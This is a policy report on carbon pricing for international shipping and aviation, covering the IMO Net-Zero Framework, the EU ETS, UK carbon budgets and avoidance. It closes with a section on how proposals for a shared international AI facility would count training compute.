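Suppose a container ship burns 20,000 tonnes of ordinary fuel oil in 2028. Each tonne contains about 40,200 megajoules, so the ship uses 804 million megajoules. At 95.5 grams of CO2 equivalent per megajoule, it emits 76,780 tonnes. The limits that year are 89.6 grams per megajoule (base) and 77.4 grams per megajoule (direct compliance).

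| Part of the ship's emissions | Tonnes | Price per tonne | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the stricter limit | 62,260 | None | None |
| Between the two limits | 9,750 | $100 | $0.98 million |
| Above the looser limit | 4,770 | $380 | $1.81 million |
| Total | 76,780 | | $2.79 million |

The ship's fuel costs $16.7 million at about $834 a tonne, the average price that Ship & Bunker listed for 20 large ports in early December 2026, so the charge adds 17% to the fuel bill. If the ship still burned the same fuel in 2035 and prices had not changed, it would owe about $10.2 million.

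The operator could avoid the expensive part of the charge by replacing 8% of the fuel oil with a fuel that emits 19 grams per megajoule. This would bring the ship just under the base target and cut the charge by about $1.8 million, or roughly $1,140 for each tonne of fuel oil replaced. Beyond that point, replacing another tonne saves only about $300. The design therefore encourages every ship operator to make a small first switch, but any further switching depends mainly on rewards from the fund and sales of surplus units.

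The incentive to burn less fuel is also much stronger than in aviation. An extra tonne of ordinary fuel would cost this ship about $140 in charges, compared with about $7 for jet fuel under CORSIA.

A rough calculation suggests that the fund would depend heavily on the cheaper units, priced at $100. Large ships burn about 210 million tonnes of fuel a year. In 2028, they would pay about $29 billion if they all carried on as before, or about $10 billion, all at the $100 rate, if they all just met the base target. India Shipping News' *US fails to block world's first global carbon price, but adoption delayed* gives an estimate of up to $15 billion a year from 2030, which suggests that most ships would reach the base target or get close to it.

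However, the framework doesn't limit total emissions or make any country responsible for them. A company that adds a second identical ship owes twice as much, but because the limit applies to each ship separately, the company is no further from meeting it.

### How the IMO amends its rules

An amendment to MARPOL goes through three stages. First, the committee approves a draft, which the IMO must circulate for at least six months. The countries that are party to Annex VI then adopt it by a two-thirds majority of those voting. The last stage is acceptance by those countries, and a dispute over how it should work helped stall the framework in October 2025.

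The *MEPC ES 2 meeting summary* from LISCR, the company that runs Liberia's ship register, describes the two procedures for accepting an amendment. Under tacit acceptance, the usual procedure for MARPOL's technical rules, an amendment takes effect unless a third of the parties object, or parties with half the world's tonnage do. Under explicit acceptance, it takes effect only if two thirds of the parties, with half the world's tonnage between them, notify the IMO that they accept it.

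About 108 countries are parties to Annex VI. Under tacit acceptance, 36 of them would have to object in writing to stop the framework. Explicit acceptance would instead require 72 to complete their own approval procedures, so opponents could win simply because too few countries did so. New IMO conventions, which need explicit acceptance, have been slow to enter into force. The ballast water convention took 13 years, and the ship recycling convention took 16.

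The tonnage test gives a few flag states great weight. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register over 40% of the world's tonnage. With one or two other states that have large registers, they could block an amendment by objecting under the tacit procedure or by taking no action under the explicit one. The United States has a small merchant fleet under its own flag, so it can't block a rule through tonnage unless states with large registers join it.

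Flag states also do much of the enforcement. They, or companies acting for them, issue the certificates that ships need and verify the fuel data that operators report. Port inspectors provide a second check, since they can apply IMO rules to foreign ships.

### The votes of 2025

The committee approved the framework in April 2025 by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions. Green Award's *MEPC 83* (2025) calls the formal vote unusual for the IMO. The United States had left the talks before the vote, and Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters voted against. Several Pacific island states abstained because they thought the charge was too weak. Of the countries that voted for or against, 80% were in favour, above the two thirds needed for adoption in October. If adopted, the rules would have entered into force in March 2027, and ships would have had to comply from 2028.

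During those six months the United States campaigned against adoption. It lobbied governments in their capitals and approached individuals, according to *A year's delay for shipping's decarbonisation* by Seas At Risk, an alliance of environmental groups that wanted the framework adopted. On 10 October, four days before the session opened, the US secretaries of state, energy and transportation publicly listed measures they were considering against countries that supported the framework. These included extra port fees, a ban on some countries' ships entering US ports, visa restrictions for crews and sanctions on officials. The measures would have most harmed flag states and countries that supply many of the world's seafarers.

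Bureau Veritas, which inspects and certifies ships, reports that a challenge to tacit acceptance hardened the division between delegates. On the last day, just after Brazil had asked for a vote, Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year. The motion passed 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, so governments never voted on the framework itself. Argus Media's *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025) notes that some countries that had backed the framework in April voted for delay, and Greece, Cyprus and Japan abstained.

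Winning the adjournment took fewer votes than adopting the framework would have. Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions* explains that opponents needed only 54 votes to adjourn, because abstentions don't count. They would have needed just over a third of the votes to defeat adoption, and they may have had those too, since only 46% of the countries that took a side voted to continue. Some of the 57 countries that voted to adjourn might still have voted for the framework if the motion had failed, so the result doesn't prove that the framework would have lost. But its supporters could no longer count on winning.

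### A year of talks

The committee next met from 27 April to 1 May 2026, and nearly 100 delegations spoke about the framework. Lloyd's Register's *MEPC 84 summary report* (2026) says no compromise was possible at that stage between countries that wanted the framework adopted with minimal change and those that wanted its requirements to depend on "market readiness". IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee "back on track" towards consensus* (2026) quotes Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez, who was more upbeat: "We are back on track, but we have to rebuild trust." The committee scheduled two rounds of working group talks and reserved 4 December to resume the adjourned session.

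By then several governments had offered alternatives, which Sea and Job summarises. Japan proposed dropping the carbon price. Panama and Liberia, which have the two largest ship registers, wanted to drop it and loosen the fuel limits. Fiji said it would ask for a levy on all emissions if others reopened the framework.

The framework survived the first round of talks in early September largely intact, despite a push by the United States and several oil producers to weaken it (Schuler 2026, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*). Researchers at University College London (UCL) who follow the talks found that most delegations still supported an emissions price and a fund. Their lead author, Tristan Smith, saw "clear potential for a return to a strong policy solution" that year (ENGINE, *IMO majority holds firm on GHG pricing and fund*).

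The second round, from 23 to 27 November, went worse. Japan and Singapore led informal talks and wrote a summary, but some countries objected to giving it formal status. By UCL's count, reported in Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026), most of the countries that spoke still wanted two limits and a central fund, while a minority, mainly oil producers, pressed for a single limit. Support had also grown for letting companies put money directly into projects. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reports that several delegations now argued that Annex VI could not contain a compulsory payment.

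When the committee opened its next session on 30 November, the IMO extended that session to include Friday 4 December, the day reserved for the adjourned session. The extension ruled out a vote on adoption in 2026.

### The outline of December 2026

The session ended with a "possible outline" for a new package, which the chair of the greenhouse gas working group had put forward. Press accounts differ on its status. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the closing plenary approved the text. The IMO's closing statement, carried in The Shipping Tribune's *IMO moves towards convergence on new rules to cut ship emissions*, says the outline will be the basis for further talks and quotes Dominguez telling delegates that it "is not agreed text". Governments have therefore agreed on a starting point for negotiations,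 but they could still change any part of it.

The outline replaces the two limits with one, which splits into two at some later date. It doesn't say when, how strict either limit would be or what a unit would cost. The ship in the example shows how much depends on those blanks. Under the framework it would owe $2.79 million. With a single limit, still using the 2028 figures, it would owe:

| Position of the single limit | At $100 a tonne | At $380 a tonne |
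|---|---|---|
| Base target | $0.48 million | $1.81 million |
| Direct compliance target | $1.45 million | $5.52 million |

A single limit could be stricter than the original two, but few people involved expect that. The fund would lose the most if the limit were set near the base target, because ships that met it would pay nothing and the roughly $10 billion a year from the cheaper units would disappear.

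The outline also adds an "invest compliance option", based on an idea from a group of countries that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq. A company whose ship missed the limit could invest in projects that help shipping decarbonise, instead of paying into the fund. Carbon Brief points out that the text allows "investments with returns". If the company in the example put its $2.79 million into a fuel terminal and earned a normal commercial return, missing the limit would cost it almost nothing. A delegate told Carbon Brief that nobody really knew how the option would work. The delegate expected the money to go to profitable projects and small island states to benefit last. The EU, Kenya, the UK and Pacific countries had criticised the Saudi version during the week. The option would fund some fuel plants and port equipment, but companies might have built many of them anyway.

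Entry into force moves from 2027 to 2029, and ships would first have to comply in 2030. The strategy's first checkpoint is also in 2030, so the charge could do little to help shipping reach it, except by encouraging companies to prepare early.

Even this timetable has almost no slack. The working group meets from 31 March to 6 April 2027, and the committee holds a one-day session on 8 April. The adjourned session could resume on 15 October, if the committee agrees that week. Governments would need to approve a text on 8 April to adopt it in October, because the IMO has to circulate an approved draft for six months. Tacit acceptance and entry into force take at least another 16 months, so the text could enter into force in February 2029 at the earliest. If governments chose explicit acceptance instead, the date would be unpredictable.

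The original framework is still an approved draft, and Schuler describes it as technically on the table, but it is unlikely to return in its old form. According to Gao, Dominguez said the April talks would focus on the new text and would not reconsider the framework.

### The case against the charge

Opponents argue that a charge would raise transport costs and distort trade. For most goods the initial effect would be small. The Shanghai to Hamburg voyage in the earlier example used 2,000 tonnes of fuel, so at about $140 a tonne the charge would be $280,000, or $28 per container on a ship carrying 10,000 of them. The effect would be larger for bulky, cheap cargo such as grain and for remote countries that import most of their food. The charge would also rise quickly after 2030 for ships that didn't change fuel. Some governments also worried about the administrative and financial burden on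 themselves, according to *Recap IMO MEPC ES2*, a summary by the superyacht builders' association SYBAss.

The argument about fuel supply is stronger. Biofuels more than doubled their share of reported marine fuel in 2025, but only to 1.2%. The example ship would have needed 8% clean fuel to meet the looser limit in 2028 and about 24% to meet the stricter one. Wind power and some kinds of gas would have helped, but many ships would have paid because they couldn't find enough clean fuel. That is why "market readiness" would tie the limits to the fuel available. Supporters reply that fuel producers won't build plants until a rule guarantees them customers. The main shipowners' association, the International Chamber of Shipping, agrees. Its secretary general, Thomas Kazakos, said after the December session that regulatory certainty was urgently needed to unlock "multi-billion-dollar investment"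 (Ship & Bunker's *ICS Expresses Disappointment Over Lack of Deal on Net-Zero Framework* (2026)). The outline is meant to satisfy both sides, with slow cuts at first, steeper ones later and regular reviews of fuel supply.

The US government's main objection is constitutional. It calls the charge a global tax imposed by an unelected UN body. Under tacit acceptance, a country could become bound to a scheme that collects billions of dollars without its legislature voting on it. Governments have long accepted that procedure for engine standards and sulphur limits, but those rules don't raise money for an international fund. But any party can avoid being bound by objecting in time, and a ship owes nothing if its fuel is clean enough. The United States has proposed a voluntary reward instead, which would avoid the tax objection but leave open who pays for it.

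### Island states and the search for consensus

Pacific island states see the framework as a compromise they have already made. They wanted a flat levy of up to $150 on every tonne of emissions. The example ship would then have paid about $11.5 million in its first year, four times its charge under the framework, and a slower or smaller ship would always have paid less. In a statement attached to the December outline, Tonga warned that the outline only delayed "the major fights" until the next session, when the differences might be insurmountable.

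Dominguez defends the decision not to force a vote. He argues that governments still have to write guidelines, certify fuels and check what ships report, and that dividing them to pass a rule would make this work harder. He has a point, since the IMO has no inspectors of its own and depends on flag and port states. If the United States refused to apply the charge in its ports and a few large registers enforced it loosely, ships that paid would compete with ships that didn't.

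The IMO's history is evidence against his view. In 2011 its members adopted the design rule over the votes of China, Brazil and Saudi Arabia, and shipyards around the world have built to it since. But a design rule is easier to enforce than a yearly payment, and in 2011 no major power was threatening to punish the countries that voted for the rule.

The search for consensus has also changed the proposal. Only a minority supported the single limit on 27 November, but a week later it was in the text that all countries will negotiate from. Most of the countries that spoke had not changed their minds. They accepted a weaker starting point because they doubted they could win a vote or feared the consequences of winning one. Smith is more hopeful, suggesting in comments published by the marine engineers' institute IMarEST that the more ambitious governments think a stronger deal is still possible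 and worth another delay.

The delay hurts companies that ordered cleaner ships early, because they now have to compete with cheaper, conventional ones for at least two more years. It also hurts the islands. Tuvalu's foreign minister, Simon Kofe, said they were willing to "bring the fight elsewhere", for example to the International Court of Justice. Smith advises companies to plan for a mixture of IMO, regional and national rules.

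## The EU and the UK: counting these emissions anyway

The EU and the UK have acted on international aviation and shipping emissions without waiting for ICAO and the IMO. The EU makes airlines and shipping companies buy permits for some of their international emissions. The UK has included its share of these emissions in a binding national budget, so its government is responsible for them.

### Flights join the EU carbon market

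The EU Emissions Trading System (ETS) began in 2005 with power stations and factories. The EU caps their combined emissions and issues a matching number of allowances. Companies must hand in one allowance for every tonne of CO2 they emit, and can buy allowances from each other. CORSIA, by contrast, requires airlines to offset only emissions above a baseline.

A 2008 law added aviation to the EU's emissions trading system from January 2012. It covered the full distance of every flight into or out of the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. An American airline flying from San Francisco to London therefore needed allowances for the fuel it burned over North America and the Atlantic. Airlines were to get most of their allowances free, so the early cost was small. Opponents objected mainly to the EU's claim to regulate emissions so far from its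 territory.

### The airlines' court case

The US airlines' trade association, with American, Continental and United, challenged the law in London, and the English court referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice. The airlines argued that the EU was regulating foreign airspace and the high seas, that the Kyoto Protocol had reserved aviation emissions for ICAO, and that the EU-US aviation agreement exempted their fuel from tax.

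The airlines lost on every point on 21 December 2011, days before the scheme began. The court held that Kyoto's instruction was too imprecise for them to rely on, and that ICAO's founding treaty did not bind the EU, which had never joined it. It also found that the EU was not overreaching its territory, because the law applied only to aircraft whose operators chose to use a European airport. An aircraft standing at Heathrow was fully under European jurisdiction, so the EU could set conditions for using the airport, even if it calculated the charge from emissions elsewhere. The court ruled that the allowances were not a fuel tax, because an airline's cost depended on the market price and on how many free allowances it held.

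The territorial argument is similar to the one that lets a port apply IMO rules to any ship that enters. But the ruling settled only what EU law allowed, and other governments were free to reject it.

### Retaliation and retreat

China told its airlines in early 2012 not to take part without permission, and held up Airbus orders worth billions of dollars. India also told its airlines not to comply. In February more than 20 governments met in Moscow and agreed on a list of possible countermeasures. The US Congress passed a law allowing the transportation secretary to bar American airlines from taking part.

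In November 2012, the Commission proposed to "stop the clock" by suspending the charge on flights to and from other continents, before airlines had to hand in any allowances for that year. The EU said it wanted to give ICAO time to agree on a global measure, but Destination 2050, a European aviation industry alliance, attributes the decision to the foreign reactions.

The EU meant the suspension to be short but has renewed it three times, most recently until 31 December 2026. The suspension removed most aviation emissions from the scheme. From 2013, the EU would have issued about 210 million aviation allowances a year under the original scheme, but it issued about 38 million under the reduced one.

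Even on the remaining flights, airlines have emitted more than their allocation every year except 2020 and 2021, according to *Putting a seat belt on allowance use* (2026) by the climate think tank Sandbag. This is legal because airlines can buy allowances from other sectors. Each extra tonne an airline emits leaves one fewer allowance for a power station or factory. Sandbag wants to reduce airlines' access to those allowances gradually, so that aviation has to cut more of its own emissions.

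### What the Commission decided about CORSIA

When legislators last renewed the suspension, in 2023, they required the Commission to judge by July 2026 whether CORSIA was in line with the Paris Agreement and whether participating countries produced more than 70% of international aviation emissions. Euronews (2026) cited an industry estimate that put those countries' share at about 60%.

The European Commission said on 17 July 2026 that CORSIA "has not been sufficiently strengthened yet" (*Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review*, 2026). CORSIA's compulsory phase starts in 2027, so the objection to its coverage may not last. The objection to its ambition is stronger, because most emissions on covered routes will still need no offsetting.

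The Commission proposed charging flights that leave the EEA for airports within 5,000 kilometres of Frankfurt, a narrower scope than the full one of 2012. This would include Paris to Dubai but not Paris to New York. Arriving flights would still not be charged, except for business jets. GreenAir News, which covers aviation and the environment, reports that the charge would start in 2029 and run for four years, subject to a review in 2032. If CORSIA was working well by then, the EU would return to roughly the present scope. If not, the Commission might propose charging all departing flights.

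Clyde & Co's *EU-ETS* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes further exemptions inside the radius for destinations that account for less than 15,000 tonnes of CO2 a year and for flights involving the least developed countries and listed small island states.

A traveller from Lyon to Bangkok who changes planes in Frankfurt now pays a carbon cost on the first leg, but one who changes in Istanbul pays none. The radius is meant to remove that advantage by charging for the flight to Istanbul. It also leaves out every airport in the United States and China, which de Briant (2026), in *EU expands aviation carbon market as doubts grow over global emissions rules*, describes as an attempt to avoid another backlash.

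Transport & Environment (T&E) calculated that the proposal would put a carbon price on about 21 million more tonnes of CO2 but leave 47% of European aviation emissions without one. T&E's later *What the 2026 ETS review means for transport* estimates that the new scope would cover about 59% of emissions from departing flights, while the current scope covers less than half.

Even this limited extension may not survive. The 24 Orë article *Presidenca irlandeze e BE-së propozon heqjen e zgjerimit të tregut të karbonit* (2026) reported on 8 December that Ireland, which chairs the negotiations among member states, had removed the extension from the draft compromise. A group of member states had already defended the existing arrangement, in which the ETS covers flights within Europe and CORSIA covers those beyond, as a "carefully calibrated balance" in a paper published by the Council of the European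 Union. Parliament's environment committee adopted its own position on the wider ETS reform by 54 votes to 31, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back stricter carbon trading rules, split with Commission's vision for 2030* (2026), and the full Parliament is due to vote later in December.

So flights longer than 5,000 kilometres will probably stay outside the ETS until at least 2032, and shorter flights out of Europe may too. But the suspension expires at the end of 2026, and unless legislators renew the suspension, the ETS's scope will widen automatically. They would still have some time to fix this afterwards, because airlines don't have to surrender allowances for 2027 until September 2028.

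### Half of each voyage

The EU added ships in 2024, with a different attribution rule. Companies owe allowances for all emissions in EU ports and on voyages between them, but for only half of the emissions on voyages to or from a port outside the EU. The European Commission (2025) explains that, without an equivalent global charge, countries outside the EU can decide what to do about the other half. If the country at the other end adopted the same rule, the two charges would cover all of the voyage's emissions exactly once.

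The rule applies to most cargo and passenger ships of at least 5,000 gross tons. Companies had to cover 40% of the emissions counted under it for 2024, 70% for 2025 and all of them from 2026, when it also began to include methane and nitrous oxide.

The container ship from the earlier example emits 6,300 tonnes between Shanghai and Hamburg. The EU ignores stops made only for fuel, so if the ship just refuels in Singapore, its company owes allowances for half the total, or 3,150 tonnes. If it also loads or unloads cargo there, a new voyage starts in Singapore and the company owes allowances for 2,520 tonnes.

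The Commission values 400 million allowances at about €30 billion, or €75 each. At that price, the ship's bill is about €236,000 in the first case and €189,000 in the second. The ETS is also much stronger than CORSIA on the flights it covers. Burning an extra tonne of jet fuel costs an airline about €237 in allowances at that price, compared with about $7 in credits under CORSIA.

The EU raised its 2024 emissions cap by about 78 million allowances to include shipping. The increase equals roughly a tenth of the CO2 from international shipping worldwide, although it also covers some domestic traffic. At €75 each, the added allowances would be worth nearly €6 billion a year.

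The Commission gives revenue only for the whole ETS, which has raised more than €270 billion since 2013, mostly from power stations and industry. The sums for aviation are smaller. According to GreenAir News, EU climate commissioner Wopke Hoekstra said that €15 billion would go back to the sector between 2029 and 2040 under the July proposals, compared with €1.5 billion over eight years at present.

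### Have ships avoided the charge?

A company can cut its bill by stopping just outside the EU. Suppose the example ship unloads some containers at Felixstowe in England before it continues to Hamburg. The last leg emits about 200 tonnes, so the company owes allowances for 100 tonnes instead of 3,150 and saves around €229,000. Felixstowe is almost on the way, and Britain's carbon market does not yet charge for international voyages.

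The EU anticipated part of this. It keeps a list of nearby ports that mainly transfer containers between ships, currently Tanger Med in Morocco and East Port Said in Egypt. A container ship's stop at a listed port does not start a new voyage. Felixstowe is not on the list because most of its cargo is British trade. That trade also makes avoidance hard to identify, because a ship that always served both ports can save the same amount by visiting Felixstowe first, and its tracking data will look like ordinary trade.

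Puertos del Estado, Spain's state ports authority, monitors ship movements for signs of avoidance. Its *July 2026 Summary Report* (2026) describes the extra port call and two other methods. In route splitting, a large ship unloads at a hub outside the EU and smaller ships carry the containers in. The EU's list does little against this because the large ship never enters an EU port. In the other, freight moves from ferries to lorries. Those emissions are still counted, since fuel for road transport counts towards national totals, but total emissions may rise.

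The measured effect so far is small. Nine member states raised concerns in 2024, but the Commission's first review, in March 2025, found no significant evidence of avoidance and no general shift of container transfers to ports outside the EU, according to Agence Europe's *Extension of Emissions Trading System to maritime sector shows no significant evidence*. T&E's *No room for evasion* also reports no systemic pattern in traffic since the charge began, although T&E wants tighter rules.

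This was an easy test for the EU rule. In 2024 the example ship would have owed allowances for only 1,260 tonnes, so avoiding the charge saved 40% of what it saves now. Attacks in the Red Sea were also forcing ships to sail around Africa, which makes changes in port traffic hard to interpret. European ports are more worried than the Commission, and their association, ESPO, says the charge is diverting cargo to ports outside the EU (Ferry Shipping News' *ESPO Calls for EU ETS Reform to Protect Ports and Short-Sea Shipping*). Ports have a reason to overstate the problem because they fear losing business, but they would also notice it early.

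Shipping emissions under the ETS fell by around 3% in 2025, according to Marine Link's *EU Emissions Trading System Sustains Downward Trend in Emissions* (2026), but slower sailing, weaker trade and avoidance could each produce a fall of that size, so the emissions data do not settle the matter. The July proposal would strengthen safeguards against avoidance by container ships and extend the charge to some ships as small as 400 gross tons. Data from 2026, the first full-price year, should provide much better evidence.

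### British headroom

Under the UK's Climate Change Act 2008, the government sets a legal limit on national emissions for each five-year period, called a carbon budget. The Act left international aviation and shipping out of these budgets but required ministers to take them into account when setting the limits. Ministers did this by setting tighter limits for everything else, which left headroom for ships and aircraft under the long-term target.

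The original 2050 target, an 80% cut, allowed emissions of about 160 million tonnes a year. The Climate Change Committee, the government's statutory adviser, reserved about 40 million of those as headroom for international aviation and shipping and planned for 120 million from the rest of the economy. For the fifth budget, the committee recommended 1,765 million tonnes including international shipping. The government legislated 1,725 million without it, leaving out shipping's 40 million tonnes over five years.

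Headroom is a reserve of the kind described at the start, and no law required the uncounted emissions to stay within it. If those emissions had grown from 40 to 55 million tonnes a year, the government could have met its budget exactly while the country's total emissions exceeded what the planners had in mind.

| Carbon budget | Limit (million tonnes CO2e) | Average per year | International aviation and shipping |
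|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth, 2028–2032 | 1,725 | 345 | Not counted, headroom left |
| Sixth, 2033–2037 | 965 | 193 | Counted |
| Seventh, 2038–2042 | 535 | 107 | Counted |

The first four budgets followed the same approach as the fifth. Parliament set the sixth in 2021 at a level that assumed it would include these emissions, but didn't change the accounting rule. If later ministers had never changed it, the rest of the economy could have emitted the tonnes set aside for ships and aircraft.

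The government closed that loophole in 2026. In April it laid regulations before Parliament that formally include the UK's share of international aviation and shipping emissions in the sixth budget, all later budgets and the 2050 net-zero target. MPs debated them on 24 June together with the seventh budget, which became law that day, according to Climate Change Laws of the World's *The Seventh Carbon Budget* (2026). The UK government's *Carbon budgets* page now lists the regulations with the legislation for the sixth budget.

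Carbon Brief's *Q&A* describes the UK's share as emissions from journeys that start or finish at British ports and airports. The Act defines it more narrowly, as what the country must report under international practice, which is in effect the memo item based on fuel sold in the UK. A flight from London to New York therefore counts, and the return flight generally does not. Like other fuel-sale rules, this one can miss emissions from ships that serve British ports but refuel elsewhere. The UK is not a major refuelling hub like Singapore, so it could accept the rule without multiplying its national total.

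### What each approach fixes

The British approach closes the accountability gap more fully for the emissions it counts. If aviation emits 10 million tonnes a year more than planned during the seventh budget, the government has to make cuts elsewhere equal to almost a tenth of its yearly limit. It also has to answer to the Climate Change Committee, which reports every year on whether policies are on course, most recently in *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026). English courts have twice found the government's climate plans unlawful.

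But the government does not have to make airlines or shipping companies do anything. The minister responsible, Katie White, wrote in a letter reproduced by Beyond the Vote (2026) that the regulations set no "new sector-specific limits" and no new policy requirements for either industry. Counting does not start until 2033. The UK's pledge under the Paris Agreement still leaves these emissions out, so the government is accountable for them to Parliament and the UK courts but not to other countries.

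The ETS, by contrast, gives each company a reason to burn less fuel now, and its cap forces cuts elsewhere to offset growth in the emissions it covers. Its weakness is that the EU can change which flights and voyages count. When the EU dropped long-haul flights in 2012, no European government took responsibility for their emissions, which went back to being memo items. The two methods could work together, with a national budget covering the emissions and a carbon market making companies help meet it.

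### Double charging and pressure on the agencies

ICAO objects that extending the ETS would undermine CORSIA and duplicate its charges. ACI EUROPE's *Revised EU ETS aviation proposal heads in the wrong direction* (2026) makes a similar argument on behalf of airports.

Double charging exists but is currently small. If a flight from Paris to Dubai emitted 150 tonnes, the airline would pay €11,250 under the ETS. CORSIA would also require about 23 credits, using the 2024 growth factor, which would cost around $290. The Commission proposes to deduct CORSIA costs from the ETS bill, which would remove the double charge. Like double counting, paying twice is unfair but does not let emissions exceed a limit.

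The total cost matters more to airlines than the overlap. IATA's *European Emissions Trading System Expansion Adds EUR 2.4 Billion* (2026) puts the cost of the extension at €2.4 billion a year, or €21 per passenger. Divided by T&E's estimate of 21 million tonnes, that is about €114 a tonne, so IATA seems either to assume a carbon price much higher than €75 or to count more emissions than T&E does.

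The fragmentation objection is stronger, because retaliation could damage CORSIA. After the July proposal, the US transportation department said it was "deeply concerned", although no flight to the United States would be covered. Saudi Arabia and Qatar opposed the extension at an ICAO meeting in November, according to *Ausweitung des EU-Emissionshandels stößt bei ICAO-Versammlung auf Widerstand*. China, India and Brazil are about to enter CORSIA's compulsory phase, and a dispute with the EU could give them a reason to apply the scheme's rules loosely.

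Supporters of the EU's approach reply that the agencies act only under pressure. The timing in aviation supports this. ICAO had no global scheme 15 years after Kyoto, but agreed to design one within a year of the EU suspending its charge. *European Commission Proposes to Extend EU ETS to International Flights Beyond Europe*, an analysis by the US law firm Beveridge & Diamond, also places CORSIA's creation after the suspension. Yet the EU suspended the charge before it knew what ICAO would adopt, and kept renewing the suspension after ICAO chose a much weaker measure.

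Shipping is a less encouraging case. The EU was already charging ships for their emissions when governments approved the IMO's Net-Zero Framework in April 2025, but they still shelved it that October. The EU has kept its charge and promises a review to avoid double payment if the IMO adopts its own. For aviation, the 2032 review would create similar pressure by tying the ETS's reach to CORSIA's results. If ministers accept the Irish draft, the EU will have withdrawn the threat for a second time before ICAO has strengthened its scheme.

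## What proposals for a shared AI facility say about counting its compute

Several researchers have proposed that states should build advanced AI together, and most of them would also limit what anyone else may train. Their proposals go into detail on votes, security and the location of the machines. None appears to contain a rule for assigning the shared computing to countries' accounts, mainly because none gives countries an account. The limits usually apply to single training runs instead.

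All of this exists only on paper. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) places the international proposals at "the conceptual or early negotiation stage".

### MAGIC and other joint laboratories

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) is the clearest example of a proposal for a privileged shared facility, though it is now mostly of historical interest. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of work.) It proposed a single institution with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. Member states would ban training runs above about 10^24 FLOP everywhere else. Each government would make the cloud companies on its territory block larger runs, and the members would check one another's enforcement.

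That threshold is low by today's standards. The cluster in the earlier example, with 100,000 chips running at 40% of peak speed, would reach it in about seven hours.

Member states would support the facility jointly and share the benefits, which at first would mostly be scientific results. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a neutral, secure location in a country like Singapore. They also considered a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, which would be somewhat less secure.

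Safety requirements, rather than an amount of compute, would limit the facility's own training. Its researchers would start with models about as capable as the best of 2023 and move on to stronger ones only after proving the first ones safe. MAGIC's four defining features are that it is exclusive, safety-focused, secure and collective, and they include no yearly total for the facility's compute and no rule for attributing that compute to members. A per-run ban needs neither, because if a laboratory trained a model with 10^26 FLOP, an inspector would only have to confirm that it was the authorised laboratory.

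National quotas would change this, because the run's compute would have to count against some country's quota. A rule based on location would count it against Singapore's, even though the work was done for every member, much as the fuel-sale rule would assign Singapore the emissions from fuel that other countries' ships buy there.

In one variant, MAGIC would also run a "compute bank", a central stock of computing power that people could use remotely. Its operators would monitor how much computing power people used and what they used it for. They would have much of the information a quota system needs, but the proposal doesn't count this use against anyone's quota. It also leaves open whether the bank's users could exceed the limit that applies outside the facility.

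*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares MAGIC with two similar proposals, Tolga Bilge's Joint AI Safety Laboratory (JAISL) and a joint laboratory proposed by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others. Those two plans would also cap the laboratory's own compute.

| Proposal | Only the joint laboratory may go above | Nobody may go above |
|---|---|---|
| JAISL | 10^23 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
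| MAGIC | 10^24 FLOP | No such threshold listed |
| Cass-Beggs and others | A "tolerable" level of risk | An "unacceptable" level of risk, until adequate safeguards exist |

JAISL's ceiling limits the training compute of each model but not the laboratory's total. If the laboratory trained 400 models at the ceiling in a year, it would use 10^28 FLOP, all of the hypothetical global training cap in the earlier example. The Cass-Beggs version is even harder to convert into an account, because levels of risk can't be added up across laboratories.

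The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend would allow developers to train models above a compute threshold under strict audits. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause the developers' work if the risks were unacceptable.

### The case against exempting anyone

Later the same year, Miotti, who co-wrote the MAGIC proposal, published a draft treaty without the exemption, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023). The draft limits each AI system separately, although its title suggests a limit on the world's total. States would regulate systems that took more than 10^21 FLOP to develop and ban those above 10^24.

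The draft's introduction calls MAGIC promising, so its absence from the articles is not a clear rejection. A shared facility could also return later. States would negotiate the creation of an international agency that would enforce the treaty and research very powerful AI systems. The agency could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely.

The draft doesn't say whether the agency would have its own computers or whether the ban would apply to them. The duty to prohibit large systems falls on "each State Party", and an agency is not a state. The host country would presumably have to forbid an oversized run on its territory, unless the agreement setting up the agency exempted its shared laboratory.

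Critics of an exempt laboratory argue that it contradicts the reason for having a limit. States would ban large runs because nobody knows how to keep the resulting systems under control, and that is true whether a company, an army or an international consortium operates the computers. They also argue that if the threshold is low enough that exceeding it is clearly safe, countries will want to exceed it for important projects of their own, and if it is high enough that exceeding it might be catastrophic, the consortium shouldn't exceed it either. They add that governments and the public could accept a rule without exceptions more easily than one that leaves a dangerous technology to a group deemed more responsible.

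This argument is strong if the main danger is that nobody can control the system, but weaker if the danger also depends on how developers behave. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that competition favours unsafe systems, because safety work is slow and the less safe systems are often more capable and easier to sell. A laboratory without competitors could stop and wait, and could guard its models better than a company in a hurry to release them. But these advantages depend on the members sticking to a cautious plan, and a numerical ceiling like JAISL's would make it harder for them to abandon it.

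Better accounting would not answer the critics, because if the danger lies in one very large model, dividing its compute among twelve national quotas doesn't make it safer. Attributing compute to countries matters only when a treaty limits the total.

### MIRI's agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is much more detailed and exempts no laboratory. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The agreement would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in writing.

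No institution would have a standing right to exceed these limits. The proposal mentions a globally monitored development project only as a possible condition for lifting the halt, alongside a record of several years of successful safety research.

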